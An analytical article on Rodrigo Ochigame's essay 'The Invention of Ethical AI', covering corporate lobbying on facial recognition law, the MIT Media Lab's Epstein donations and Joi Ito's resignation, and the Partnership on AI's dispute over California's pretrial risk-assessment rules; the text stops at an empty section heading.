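# Rodrigo Ochigame's account of the MIT Media Lab, Joi Ito and the Epstein scandal

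## The essay and Ochigame's position at the Media Lab

The Intercept, an American investigative news site, published Rodrigo Ochigame's essay *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* on 20 December 2019. Ochigame argues that technology companies promoted university research on the ethics of artificial intelligence because talk of ethics helped them avoid laws restricting what they sell. Ochigame wrote partly from firsthand experience, having worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Joichi (Joi) Ito directed the lab from 2011 to September 2019.

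Ochigame worked in Ito's group as a graduate student researcher for 14 months and stopped on 15 August 2019, immediately after Ito published a first apology for his ties to the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame therefore joined in about June 2018, when the field's main funding body and the industry's main membership body already existed. The essay relies on other people's recollections and published material for how the field began, but its account of late 2018 and early 2019 is firsthand.

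Ochigame has since finished a doctorate at MIT and is now an assistant professor of anthropology at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Leiden's current profile describes Ochigame as a historian and anthropologist of computing, with one project on unorthodox models of computational reasoning during the Cold War and another on how scientists use machine learning. "The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness", a longer historical piece published by Phenomenal World in January 2020, continues the argument of the 2019 essay and again describes research on fair algorithms as a "corporate-sponsored field".

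The essay presents Ito as something of a puzzle, because he had no formal training in AI ethics, yet President Barack Obama called him an expert on it in 2016. The word "expert" comes from Ochigame, but MIT News, the university's news service, supports the description. When Obama guest-edited an issue of the magazine WIRED that autumn, he chose Ito for a one-on-one conversation about AI at the White House. From 2017 Ito also had money to give out through the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the AI ethics fund). By the time the essay appeared, he had resigned from MIT over Epstein's donations. Ito's lack of training is a weak complaint by itself, since by Ochigame's own account the field barely existed before 2017 and hardly anyone could have trained in it. But it does raise the better question of why such a new field acquired experts and money so fast.

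"Ethical AI", the phrase in the essay's title, is Ochigame's label for talk of voluntary principles and technical fixes in place of legal limits on AI, and Ochigame always puts it in quotation marks. Most of Ochigame's examples are from 2018. Microsoft published ethical principles in January, Facebook announced a tool called Fairness Flow in May, Google issued "responsible practices" in June, and IBM released a toolkit called AI Fairness 360 in September. That same year, the public learned of Google's contract with the Pentagon for computer vision software, Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police departments, and Microsoft's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. Ochigame reads the announcements as a way of changing the subject. The timing supports this reading only loosely, because Microsoft's principles came out two months before the first of the 2018 controversies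 on Ochigame's list.

Companies could have published principles without help from universities, but in Ochigame's view universities added legitimation. Legitimation means making a practice look acceptable by attaching respected names or procedures to it, whether or not they change the practice. The fear is that this ends in industry capture, where a field meant to scrutinise an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. Capture can happen without anyone being dishonest. Ochigame believes that Cynthia Dwork, lead author of the 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably began the mathematical study of algorithmic fairness, had honest intentions and that corporations captured her ideas anyway.

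### Three regulatory possibilities

Some of these companies publicly asked for regulation in 2018 and 2019, which seems to contradict the essay's charge that they were avoiding it. Ochigame responds by distinguishing three options a government has for regulating a technology. It can pass no law, which leaves ethical principles and responsible practices voluntary. It can pass moderate rules, which encourage or require technical adjustments that do not conflict much with profits. Or it can pass restrictive rules, which curb or ban deployment. The industry tends to accept the first two and oppose the third. "Ethical AI" makes that position respectable because, if the problem with a system is bias, the remedy is a less biased system, which companies can still sell.

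The essay uses facial recognition as its worked example. Where there is no law, a police force can buy any system it likes, and the vendor's own promises are the main check. Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, a company policy statement from December 2018, contains six such promises, including fairness, transparency and a ban in the company's terms of service on unlawful discrimination.

In the same document, Microsoft also asked for legislation. It argued that without minimum legal standards the market would become a race to the bottom, in which companies had to choose between social responsibility and commercial success. It wanted laws that would make vendors explain their systems' limits, open them to independent tests for accuracy and bias, and require a trained person to review consequential decisions. Police would need a court order, except in emergencies, to follow a specified individual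 through public places. Microsoft thought a law could deal with bias without "imposing onerous obligations on businesses". These rules are moderate in Ochigame's sense, and most leave the product on the market.

San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts went further in 2019 and banned the technology. Somerville's council voted unanimously on 27 June, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. Ochigame calls these bans strict, but they prohibit only government use and don't cover private businesses, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

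Microsoft was meanwhile lobbying in Washington, its home state. In May 2019 *Microsoft opposes new Washington state facial-recognition bill*, a digest from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, relayed a report that the company found one bill too restrictive and had backed another. The bill it opposed would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until they met certain requirements, such as a report from the state attorney general that the technology was not biased. Bias testing therefore appears on both sides of the line Ochigame draws. Microsoft wanted outsiders to be able to test systems already in use, while the stricter bill would have barred agencies from using the systems until they passed a test.

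Ochigame suggests that a large company might prefer mild rules to none because compliance takes specialised teams, which big firms can afford more easily than small ones. Microsoft's own statements make this plausible. The company reported that its algorithms had ranked at or near the top of 127 in a recent US government evaluation, so it could expect to do well in mandatory accuracy tests. Its president, Brad Smith, also said that Washington State's privacy framework would become the de facto world standard because both Microsoft and Amazon would be subject to it. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported his remark when the bill failed in April 2019. These statements don't prove a motive, since a firm that sincerely feared a race to the bottom would have asked for much the same law.

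Events after the essay came out are a better test. Washington passed a facial recognition law in 2020, and Quartz, a business news site, reported that a Microsoft employee had written it and that the company had lobbied hard for it. The law's text, in the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* chapter, supports the claim of influence. In 2018 Microsoft had asked that vendors provide "an application programming interface or other technical capability", which lets outsiders test the software, and the statute uses the same words. If tests find material unfair differences between groups, the vendor has ninety days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. Agencies must ensure "meaningful human review" of decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and health care. Smith welcomed the law as "a significant breakthrough", according to The Next Web's *Washington state passes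 Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020).

The ACLU of Washington had wanted a moratorium and opposed the bill. It objected that agencies could use face surveillance to deny people essential services as long as someone with authority to change the decision reviewed it, and that agencies that ignored the rules would face no consequences. It also warned that weak regulations "threaten to legitimize" the spread of the technology, which is Ochigame's argument about legitimation applied to a statute. But the law does require a warrant for ongoing surveillance and real-time identification, with exceptions for emergencies and missing persons, and it forbids police to treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause.

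Other states have mostly followed the moderate path. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted fifteen states that limited police use at the end of 2024, mostly by setting conditions on it. Virginia supports Ochigame's argument most clearly. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that the state prohibited local police from using the technology, then dropped the prohibition a year later amid rising crime and more lobbying by developers. Laperruque now lists Virginia as one of two states with testing and accuracy standards. But New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) describes a growing number of governments that have slowed, restricted or dropped some police technologies, and still cites San Francisco's ban as a leading example.

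Montana and Utah, which now require police to get a warrant, are harder to classify. A warrant rule looks restrictive because no technical adjustment can satisfy it. Yet Laperruque expects such rules to disrupt legitimate police work very little, so they may not cost vendors much either. The classification is difficult because Ochigame defines moderate regulation by its effect on profits. Without figures for those profits, a reader can call a rule moderate simply because a company agreed to it.

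The Washington case is good evidence that Microsoft lobbied for mild rules and got them, but weaker evidence that academic research helped. Quartz's reporting partly supports that link. AI ethics scholars had called for human oversight for years before "meaningful human review" became the law's central safeguard, and their field provided some of the law's vocabulary. But one of those scholars, Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin, criticized the law, telling Quartz that oversight guarantees nothing by itself and that facial images are often an unjustified basis for decisions.

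### What Ochigame saw and what readers can check

For the academic side of the argument, then, much depends on the inside evidence, and it varies a good deal in kind.

Some of the account is direct observation. Ochigame describes a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Ochigame also watched Ito raise moral concerns with executives and investors in a friendly way while asking them for money, and recalls Ito saying that he informally advised Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's foundation should fund. Readers cannot check any of this themselves. Others at the January meeting could confirm or dispute the account, but the essay does not name the Media Lab colleagues who attended.

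The internal emails are stronger evidence because they record what people wrote at the time. In some of them, from December 2018, Media Lab researchers discuss the Partnership on AI, a membership body that five large technology companies founded in 2016. Others are between Ito and David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma. Ito himself used the phrase "white washing" in a note planning the January meeting, which gives Ochigame's memory of the conversation some written support. But the essay quotes only extracts, which Ochigame chose, and it again leaves the colleagues anonymous.

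The essay draws on one substantial interview, with Dwork in 2017, when Ochigame was taking her course at Harvard and had not yet joined Ito's group. In Ochigame's retelling, Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because the firm was building an advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". The essay quotes only those four words from the conversation, but Dwork is at least a named source who could correct them. The essay also attributes a remark against ethicists to the late AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, on the word of an unnamed former colleague.

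A reader can check almost all of the rest in the public record: the companies' announcements, the city bans, the lobbying in Washington state, and the AI ethics recommendations that a Pentagon advisory board published in November 2019. The public record can't settle the essay's broadest claim, that the majority of well-funded work on "ethical AI" is aligned with the technology lobby's agenda. Ochigame gives no count of projects or grants to support the word "majority".

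The essay acknowledges several of its limits. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment on Dwork's account. Ochigame grants that some of the field's output is "useful and nuanced", especially in the humanities and social sciences. The essay also discloses that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay and a donor to the AI ethics fund, funds The Intercept. This gives little reason to suspect a bias in the essay's favour, since the essay attacks a fund that Omidyar had supported.

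Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted the essay beside other first-hand accounts in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection about industry money in AI ethics, and praised it as a "stunning example of speaking out". The reprint adds no evidence, but the editors' introduction does, and some of it counts against Ochigame's account. They write that industry support has "unquestionably" made possible a great deal of high-quality, independent scholarship. They also date the field's beginnings earlier than the essay's phrase "a field conjured by a corporate lobby" suggests. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard published an influential paper on racial discrimination in online advertising in 2013, New York University held a conference on governing algorithms that May, and civil rights groups issued principles for big data in February 2014. All of this came before the Partnership on AI and the AI ethics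 fund. Ochigame acknowledges "a handful of papers" before 2016, and Phan and colleagues agree that large technology companies supported the field from its earliest days. Their chronology fits a narrower claim than Ochigame's, that companies paid for the growth of a field that others had helped to start.

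## Epstein's donations and Joi Ito's resignation

Ito resigned from MIT over donations from Epstein, who had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution and to soliciting prostitution, and had served 13 months in jail. The donations had little to do with AI ethics, but they bear on Ochigame's argument about legitimation because a donor with a bad reputation was giving money to a respected institution.

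Linda Stone, a member of the Media Lab's advisory council, introduced Ito to Epstein in February 2013 at a TED conference in California. They met in a hallway because the organisers had barred Epstein from the event, according to MIT Technology Review's summary of MIT's later investigation. Ito searched for Epstein online and asked acquaintances about him. In early March one of Ito's staff warned him that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with". When asked about Epstein, Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, replied that he knew him well and would take his money. The lab received Epstein's first gift in May.

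Ito also brought in Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who sat on the advisory council and later gave money to the AI ethics fund. Hoffman met Epstein at MIT in July 2013 and visited his private island in 2014 for what Ito called a fundraising event, according to Lazarus (2025), *Newly released emails and a Trump-ordered investigation have thrust billionaire LinkedIn cofounder*. In 2015 Hoffman invited Epstein to a dinner with well-known technology executives. He has said he relied on Ito's assurance that MIT had vetted and cleared Epstein. If Ito did say that, he overstated MIT's approval, since the university had agreed to take the money only if it was kept secret. Hoffman apologised in 2019, saying that by joining in such fundraising he had "helped to repair his [Epstein's] reputation".

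Federal prosecutors charged Epstein with sex trafficking after his arrest on 6 July 2019, and he died in jail on 10 August. Five days later Ito published *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, and Ochigame stopped working in his group. Ito wrote, without giving figures, that he had allowed the lab to accept Epstein's money and had also let Epstein invest in his own funds. He called this an "error in judgment", said he had never seen evidence of Epstein's crimes, and promised to raise an equal sum for survivors of trafficking. A week later, in *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT*, MIT's president apologised to the victims and said the university had received about $800,000 in total from Epstein (Reif, 2019). Two prominent researchers resigned from the lab, while hundreds of faculty, students and alumni signed a petition supporting Ito.

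The New Yorker's article of 6 September made Ito's position untenable. One of its sources was Signe Swenson, a former fundraiser at the lab, who had left in 2016 but could still open her old emails. According to the Los Angeles Times, the magazine reported that the lab had concealed the extent of its dealings with Epstein and had kept taking his gifts although MIT's donor database listed him as "disqualified". Peter Cohen, another former fundraiser at the lab, later disputed the magazine's account in *Jeffrey Epstein's Money Tainted My Workplace* (Quillette, 2020).

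Reif (2019) told the university in *Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab* that he had asked MIT's general counsel on the morning of 7 September to hire a law firm to investigate, and that Ito had resigned that afternoon as director, professor and employee. Ito also gave up a visiting professorship at Harvard and seats on the boards of the New York Times Company and two large American grant-makers, the MacArthur and Knight foundations, according to Basken's *MIT Media Lab director quits over 'hidden ties to Epstein'*. He left the board of MIT Technology Review on 7 September as well.

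### What Epstein gave

That September, estimates of Epstein's contributions in the news ranged from $525,000 to more than $8 million, mostly because they counted different things. According to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*, Goodwin Procter, the law firm MIT hired, found that Epstein gave the university $850,000 in ten gifts between 2002 and 2017. All but the first came after his conviction.

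| What the gifts supported | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky's research | 2002 | $100,000 |
| Seth Lloyd's research, outside the Media Lab | 2012, 2017 | $225,000 |
| Media Lab: Ito's discretionary account | 2013 | $100,000 |
| Media Lab: Joscha Bach's research | 2013–2014 | $300,000 |
| Media Lab: Neri Oxman's research | 2015, 2017 | $125,000 |

The last three rows cover six gifts and add up to the $525,000 that Ito acknowledged the lab had received. Epstein also invested $1.25 million in Ito's private ventures, according to Goodwin Procter. Of this, $1 million went into an investment fund that Ito managed and $250,000 into a company formed to commercialise MIT technology. Ito therefore had a business interest in a donor whose money he was urging MIT to accept. The lawyers mention the investments in a footnote and draw no conclusion from them.

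The New Yorker's figure of $7.5 million consists of $2 million from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and $5.5 million from the investor Leon Black, both of which Epstein had reportedly arranged. (Goodwin Procter put Black's gift at $5 million.) Adding Epstein's own gifts to the lab brings the total to just over $8 million, which is presumably why Axios' *MIT Media Lab director resigns over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein* (2019) described more than $8 million as donations from Epstein.

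It is still unclear whether Epstein arranged the two large gifts. Swenson told MIT Technology Review that Ito and the fundraisers regarded the money as Epstein's, and the magazine saw emails in which Ito and Cohen attributed the Gates gift to him. But the letter from Gates's office announcing that gift does not mention Epstein, and Gates's spokespeople denied that Epstein had directed any grants for Gates. Black had not said publicly whether Epstein asked him to give to MIT. The emails are good evidence of what people at the lab believed, or wanted to believe, about a donor they were courting, but much weaker evidence of why Gates gave.

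Goodwin Procter found no evidence that either man had passed on Epstein's own money. MIT News reports this as a lack of evidence that Epstein arranged the gifts, but the sentence it quotes from the lawyers is only about whose money it was, and a person can solicit a gift without paying for it. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) quotes a suggestion by Ito that Epstein could "swap donations" with someone else's foundation, and makes the opposite error by adding that the idea seems to have worked. The suggestion comes from an administrator's memory of a June 2013 meeting, and nobody has shown that a swap took place.

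Epstein's gifts of $300,000 for Joscha Bach, an AI researcher from Germany, are the clearest sign that his money could influence an appointment at the lab. Epstein introduced Bach to Ito, and Goodwin Procter found that the lab hired Bach in large part because Epstein subsidised the cost. This is no criticism of Bach's work. Epstein earmarked none of his gifts for AI ethics, so they aren't evidence that he shaped the field Ochigame describes.

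### Who hid Epstein's name

Ochigame's essay covers the scandal briefly and blames Ito for hiding Epstein's name. Three weeks after it appeared, on 10 January 2020, the executive committee of MIT's governing board released the Goodwin Procter report, which spreads the blame more widely. The lawyers had conducted 73 interviews with 59 people and reviewed more than 610,000 emails and other documents. Goodwin Procter had worked for MIT before, according to MIT News' *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* (2020), so the committee also hired Paul Weiss, a firm with no earlier relationship with the university. Paul Weiss agreed with the findings.

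MIT decided in June 2013 to keep Epstein's money. Its fundraising staff had looked into his first gift to the lab and found his conviction. Jeffrey Newton, the vice president for fundraising, was at first inclined to return the money. Ito then wrote to Newton that he had understood an anonymous gift would probably be acceptable, and that the $100,000 mattered less than what Epstein might give later. Newton consulted two other vice presidents, general counsel Gregory Morgan and treasurer Israel Ruiz. The three agreed to keep the gift and accept more, provided that the gifts were relatively small and unrestricted and that Epstein did not publicise them. MIT would record him as anonymous. The vice presidents wanted to stop him using the university to "whitewash" his reputation, a word Ito later used about AI ethics.

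Ito wanted Epstein's name kept quiet, but MIT also required the gifts to be anonymous. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could recall another case in which the university, rather than the donor, had asked for anonymity. Part of this was public well before Ochigame's essay, because Reif acknowledged the week after Ito resigned that senior administrators had known of the gifts and had agreed to take them anonymously. Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering, had also deliberately kept Epstein's criminal record from MIT when he accepted two gifts in 2012, before Ito and Epstein had met.

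Ito was responsible for some of the secrecy, though. Epstein came to campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017, mostly at Ito's invitation, and the lawyers found no evidence that anyone in the central administration knew about the visits. During a memorial event in 2016, Ito kept Epstein away from the guests in a private office. Ito had also encouraged the belief that Harvard was taking Epstein's money. When Stone told him in November 2013 that Harvard had refused to let a professor take it, Ito apparently told nobody at MIT. Three years later, he asked the chairman of the governing board to help get money from Epstein, without mentioning that Epstein was already a donor.

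The conditions did not work well in practice. Epstein's websites advertised his support for MIT, and he claimed credit for two projects there that he had not funded. The money for Bach went to a named researcher, which seems to conflict with the rule that gifts be unrestricted. The requirement that gifts be "relatively small" was also interpreted loosely. In December 2014 Ruiz told Ito that anonymous gifts of less than $10 million would be acceptable, though Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at a time.

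Morgan explained the limit in a 2017 email, writing that a gift was too large if a reasonable person might doubt that MIT could still exercise judgment independently of the donor. This test is sensible for problems like industry capture, where the worry is dependence, but it works badly for legitimation, because a donor who wants respectability may need only a modest gift followed by some time with professors.

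Goodwin Procter concluded that accepting the gifts did not breach any policy, because MIT had none on controversial donors, but that the decision resulted from "collective and significant errors in judgment". The three vice presidents had thought about MIT's reputation, but had not adequately considered the university's values, the harm to its community, or whether it was right for MIT to insist on anonymity. The firm found that the vice presidents had acted in good faith and that Reif had played no part in approving the gifts.

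In February 2019, junior staff at the lab began returning a $25,000 gift from Epstein before consulting Ito. One of them pointed out to him that the lab had just given an award to founders of the #MeToo movement, and that taking the money would "make us look like hypocrites". Ito agreed to return it and sent Epstein an apology. He had told friends and family a few months earlier that he was no longer seeking Epstein's support, but the lawyers found that he kept trying to raise money from Epstein into 2019.

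### The 2026 documents and Ito's reply

Ito rebuilt his career in Japan. He became an adviser to the government's Digital Agency in 2021 and president of the Chiba Institute of Technology, a private university near Tokyo, in July 2023. From 2024 he also advised the Global Startup Campus Initiative, a government plan to build a technology hub in Tokyo at a cost of 64 billion yen (about $407 million).

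A committee of the US House of Representatives published some of Epstein's papers in November 2025, and the Justice Department released around three million pages on 30 January 2026. Reuters' *Epstein Fallout Spills Over to Japan* (2026) reported that more than 4,000 emails in the Justice Department release showed close ties between Ito and Epstein. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's *Tech entrepreneur Joi Ito sent thousands of emails* (2026) counted over 8,000 from Ito alone. The counts are hard to reconcile, but on either one the friendship went well beyond occasional requests for money. The club also cited the journalist Taro Iwata, who found evidence of three visits by Ito to Epstein's island but no proof of any crime.

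Two of the new details concern MIT directly. Ito had told Goodwin Procter that he knew of only one occasion, in October 2015, when Epstein met MIT students. *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes a 2014 email in which Stone recommended an undergraduate to Epstein on behalf of herself and Ito, who was copied in. The student appears to have met Epstein several times from that year on. Ito may not have known about the meetings, but he had seen the introduction. The other new detail is that Epstein's 2014 trust named MIT as a fallback beneficiary, with the money to go to student aid through a "Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund". At the time, MIT was accepting his gifts on condition that they remain anonymous.

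The documents also raised questions about Hoffman's account. In 2023 he had said that the 2015 dinner was his last contact with Epstein, but by March 2026 he was saying that their contact ended in March 2018. Bloomberg's *How Jeffrey Epstein Used Reid Hoffman to Court Big Tech's Elite* (2026) reported that the files suggested a longer and more personal relationship than the fundraising he had described.

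Ito responded to the new coverage in a statement on his website. In 2019 he had taken "full responsibility", but Ito (2026) instead regrets the concern caused by "speculative media coverage" and relies heavily on the Goodwin Procter report. He says that some reports wrongly described Epstein as a "disqualified" donor who was ineligible to give. The Goodwin Procter lawyers support him on this point. They had forensic specialists examine the donor database and found that neither Epstein nor his foundations had ever been coded "disqualified". They also found that the code marks people who have stopped giving or lost interest and does not bar anyone from donating. Swenson remembers the record differently and believes she removed Epstein from "disqualified" status herself, but she too said that the label usually meant only that pursuing the person would waste a fundraiser's time.

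Ito's claim that the report confirmed he "had not violated any laws or policies" is less well supported. The finding that nobody broke a law or breached MIT policy is explicitly about the Senior Team, the top administrators around the president, and Ito was not a member. The report's other finding on policy concerns the decision to accept the gifts. Neither finding covers Ito's conduct as a whole. The lawyers were asked to establish what Epstein gave, when he visited, and what MIT's leaders knew and approved. They did not find that Ito broke any law or rule, but that falls well short of clearing him.

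Ito correctly writes in the statement that knowledgeable people advised him to accept the donations, but he omits the warnings from his staff and from Ethan Zuckerman, a Media Lab professor who told the lawyers that he had urged Ito in 2013 to break off the relationship. Ito also says the investigation examined his emails with Epstein, "including personal emails". The lawyers did see many of them, but they cautioned that their review of accounts outside MIT, text messages and deleted emails was limited. The 2026 release may therefore include material that they had not assessed.

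By then, some partners had already stepped back from the Tokyo project because of Ito's past. NDTV's *Forced To Quit Over Epstein Ties, How Joichi Ito Rebuilt His Career*, summarising a New York Times investigation, named MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Keio among them. Martial Hebert, a dean at Carnegie Mellon, had said the year before, "We will not be part of any project that involves Joi." Ito announced that he would not seek another term with the startup campus when his appointment ended on 31 March 2026, and that he would leave his Digital Agency panel the same day. He said he was leaving because the campus project had reached a milestone and he wanted to concentrate on his university. Digital Garage, a technology company he had co-founded, said he would retire as an executive in March and leave its board in June.

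Ito kept his post as president of Chiba Institute of Technology, which said at the end of February that its trust in him "remains unwavering". His term runs until 30 June 2027 (Chiba Institute of Technology, 2023).

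## The Partnership on AI and California's bail law

Ochigame's best firsthand evidence that universities lent legitimacy to an industry body comes from a dispute over bail. In much of the United States, a judge can require an arrested person to put up money before going home to await trial, and people who can't pay stay in jail. In August 2018 California enacted Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which would have abolished cash bail. Courts would have relied instead on pretrial risk assessment tools, which score how likely an arrested person is to miss court or face another arrest. A panel would have decided which probabilities counted as low, medium or high risk. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* points out that this choice would largely determine how many people stayed in jail.

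The law also required the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address "the identification and mitigation of any implicit bias" in the tools. Legislators had therefore foreseen the complaint that the tools were biased and treated bias as something the council could manage.

### Why the researchers opposed the tools

Developers build such a tool from the records of past defendants. They measure how often people with a given age, criminal history and so on later missed court or were arrested again, then combine these factors into a score. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Ito's group and a Harvard colleague, noted that nearly all the tools used regression, a standard statistical technique that developers had applied to the task since the 1970s.

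Courts have records of whom the police arrested and what happened next, but not of who committed crimes. Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) described this problem for a court commission in Illinois in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, whose 18 signatories included Ochigame and Ito. Police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes. They also arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct. At the age of 27, Black Americans were 235% more likely than white Americans to be arrested over marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates.

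A score can pass a fairness test and still have this bias, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people are awaiting trial at home in each of two districts, Northside and Southside, and police patrol Northside more heavily.

| Invented figures | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People awaiting trial at home | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who commit an offence | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those offenders whom police arrest | 50% | 25% |
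| New arrests on record | 100 | 50 |
| Risk score based on those arrests | 10% | 5% |

The scores are calibrated, meaning the predicted risk matches the share of people arrested in each district. A developer could truthfully report that the tool passed this test. But if the court treats any score above 8% as high risk, it will flag everyone from Northside and nobody from Southside, although people in the two districts behaved identically. Collecting more arrest records would only reproduce the pattern. Another common test compares false positive rates, the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged. That test would expose the gap between the districts, but it couldn't show whether behaviour or policing caused it.

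In this example, anyone who knew that police caught half the offenders in Northside and a quarter in Southside could correct the arrest counts to get 200 offenders in each. The Partnership on AI suggested a similar correction in its report, using surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed to adjust arrest data. It added that it knew of no existing tool that did this, and that researchers would first need an accepted way to check the correction. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, however, says that "there are no technical fixes for these distortions".

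This was the main substantive disagreement between the Media Lab researchers and the Partnership. The researchers' position is hard to defend for every kind of offence, because the distortion varies greatly from one to another. The police probably learn of nearly all bank robberies, as the Partnership observed, while arrests for marijuana possession are notoriously skewed.

The researchers also objected that violent crime before trial is too rare to predict well. In the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, a well-known tool, 92% of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. Jailing everyone the tool flagged would have meant jailing more than eleven people who were not arrested for violence for each one who was. The score does contain some information, since 8% of flagged people were arrested for violence, about four times the 2% rate among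 people the tool did not flag. The statement's claim that current tools can't distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's relies on other studies, which found that estimates for individuals were reliable only within very wide ranges, such as 20% to 60%.

Ito's group had not always opposed the tools outright. In November 2017 Ito, three of the lab's researchers and Cynthia Dwork signed an open letter from MIT and Harvard academics about a Massachusetts bill. *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) accepted that risk assessment tools "may have a place in the criminal justice system", but asked the state to study them before requiring their use and to set rules on fairness, local testing, training for judges, outside oversight and separate scores for separate risks.

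A month later, *Interventions over Predictions* shifted the argument from whether the tools were biased to what they should be used for. A judge may use a prediction to decide whom to hold, but it helps little in deciding how to lower the risk. The paper's example is a neighbourhood where intensive policing causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest without causing it, so a programme to change people's attitudes would not reduce arrests. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues wanted to use risk assessment for diagnosis, supported by experiments on which interventions work. They applied this to bail as well, so they were still proposing a better use for the tools.

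Ochigame, who joined the group in 2018, wrote neither document. Internal emails show that by December 2018 members of the group opposed the tools altogether, and the statement to Illinois made the same case publicly in June 2019. The essay presents this opposition as the result of the group's research and does not mention the letter to Massachusetts. The change of mind is not discreditable, but the letter's conditions closely resemble those the Partnership later published, which makes it harder to treat the Partnership's list as a sign of corporate influence. Ochigame could answer that most of the letter's signatories belonged to the MIT-Harvard initiative on AI ethics, and so were not fully free of industry influence themselves.

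### The dispute over the draft

The Partnership on AI describes itself as "not a lobbying organization", and its executive director told a congressional hearing in April 2018 that it was a resource for policymakers. In November 2018, according to The Intercept, its staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on S.B. 10 for the Judicial Council. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," they wrote. Ochigame concedes that this may not meet the legal definition of lobbying, but it was an attempt to influence how a law worked.

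The essay does not make clear that S.B. 10 had already passed. The Judicial Council was drafting rules to carry it out and could not reject the risk assessment tools, so advice to the council was likely to concern how courts should use them. Still, the Partnership could have been bolder. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, joined civil rights organisations in commenting on the same rules that December. They argued that a court must justify each detention by looking at the individual, because a score shows only that a defendant resembles a group.

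Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. One colleague told Ito and others that the draft seemed to "validate the use of RA [risk assessment]" by presenting its faults as technical ones that better data could fix. A second warned of "the risk of legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". A third agreed with Ochigame that association with MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union legitimised the Partnership, and added, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

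These emails show that the researchers made the charge of legitimation at the time, months before the Epstein scandal gave anyone a reason to turn on Ito. They are less useful as evidence about the draft, which the essay doesn't quote, so readers know it only through its critics. As for who held power, the Partnership on AI says that its members "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". On paper, this prevents a company from dictating a position, but it also prevents a university from blocking one. It doesn't show how much informal influence any member had.

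Ochigame proposed that academic and non-profit members should "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance". A colleague suggested giving the money the lab spent on the Partnership to organisations doing more substantial work on prediction in criminal justice. Ochigame also wanted the lab to side with a grassroots coalition in California that opposed the prediction tools and the expansion of jails. The coalition included Black Lives Matter and Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group for which Ochigame had volunteered. The researchers thought Ito was free to leave, since the AI ethics fund gave him money that did not come directly from the companies.

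Ito agreed with part of the criticism. David Siegel, the hedge fund co-chair, who also sat on MIT's governing board, had just proposed to him that search and social media companies regulate themselves through a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American securities firms. Ito replied that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups, and gave the Partnership as an example. He wrote that its people "water down stuff we try to say" when the lab tried to prevent the use of algorithms that seemed not to work well, such as risk scores for bail. He also raised concerns about self-regulation of personal data and social media, citing Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

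This email is the most persuasive item in the essay. Ito, the director of a member institution, was criticising the Partnership in private to a wealthy man he had described as a "potential funder", and he had nothing obvious to gain. But he may have been repeating what his own researchers had told him that month, in which case the email shows that they had convinced him and isn't a second, independent judgment of the draft. In a friendly reply, Siegel said that he shared Ito's concerns and that FINRA was "not an industry group", only "paid for by industry".

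The January 2019 meeting with Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, came next. Given his role, it would be a striking admission if he agreed that the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Ito's planning note only partly supports Ochigame's account, since it records Ito's own view that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive". Ito added, "I think it's just taking the trajectory that these things take." On this evidence, neither man believed that the companies had set out to create a sham.

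The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ochigame attributes this to alliances between companies and universities that were "too robust and convenient", but the essay does not quote Ito on his reasons. Ito still spoke out on the issue while the lab was a member, and that June he signed the statement calling the tools' flaws impossible to fix. But his researchers had objected to the lab's name being on the Partnership's list of members, and it remained there.

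### The published report
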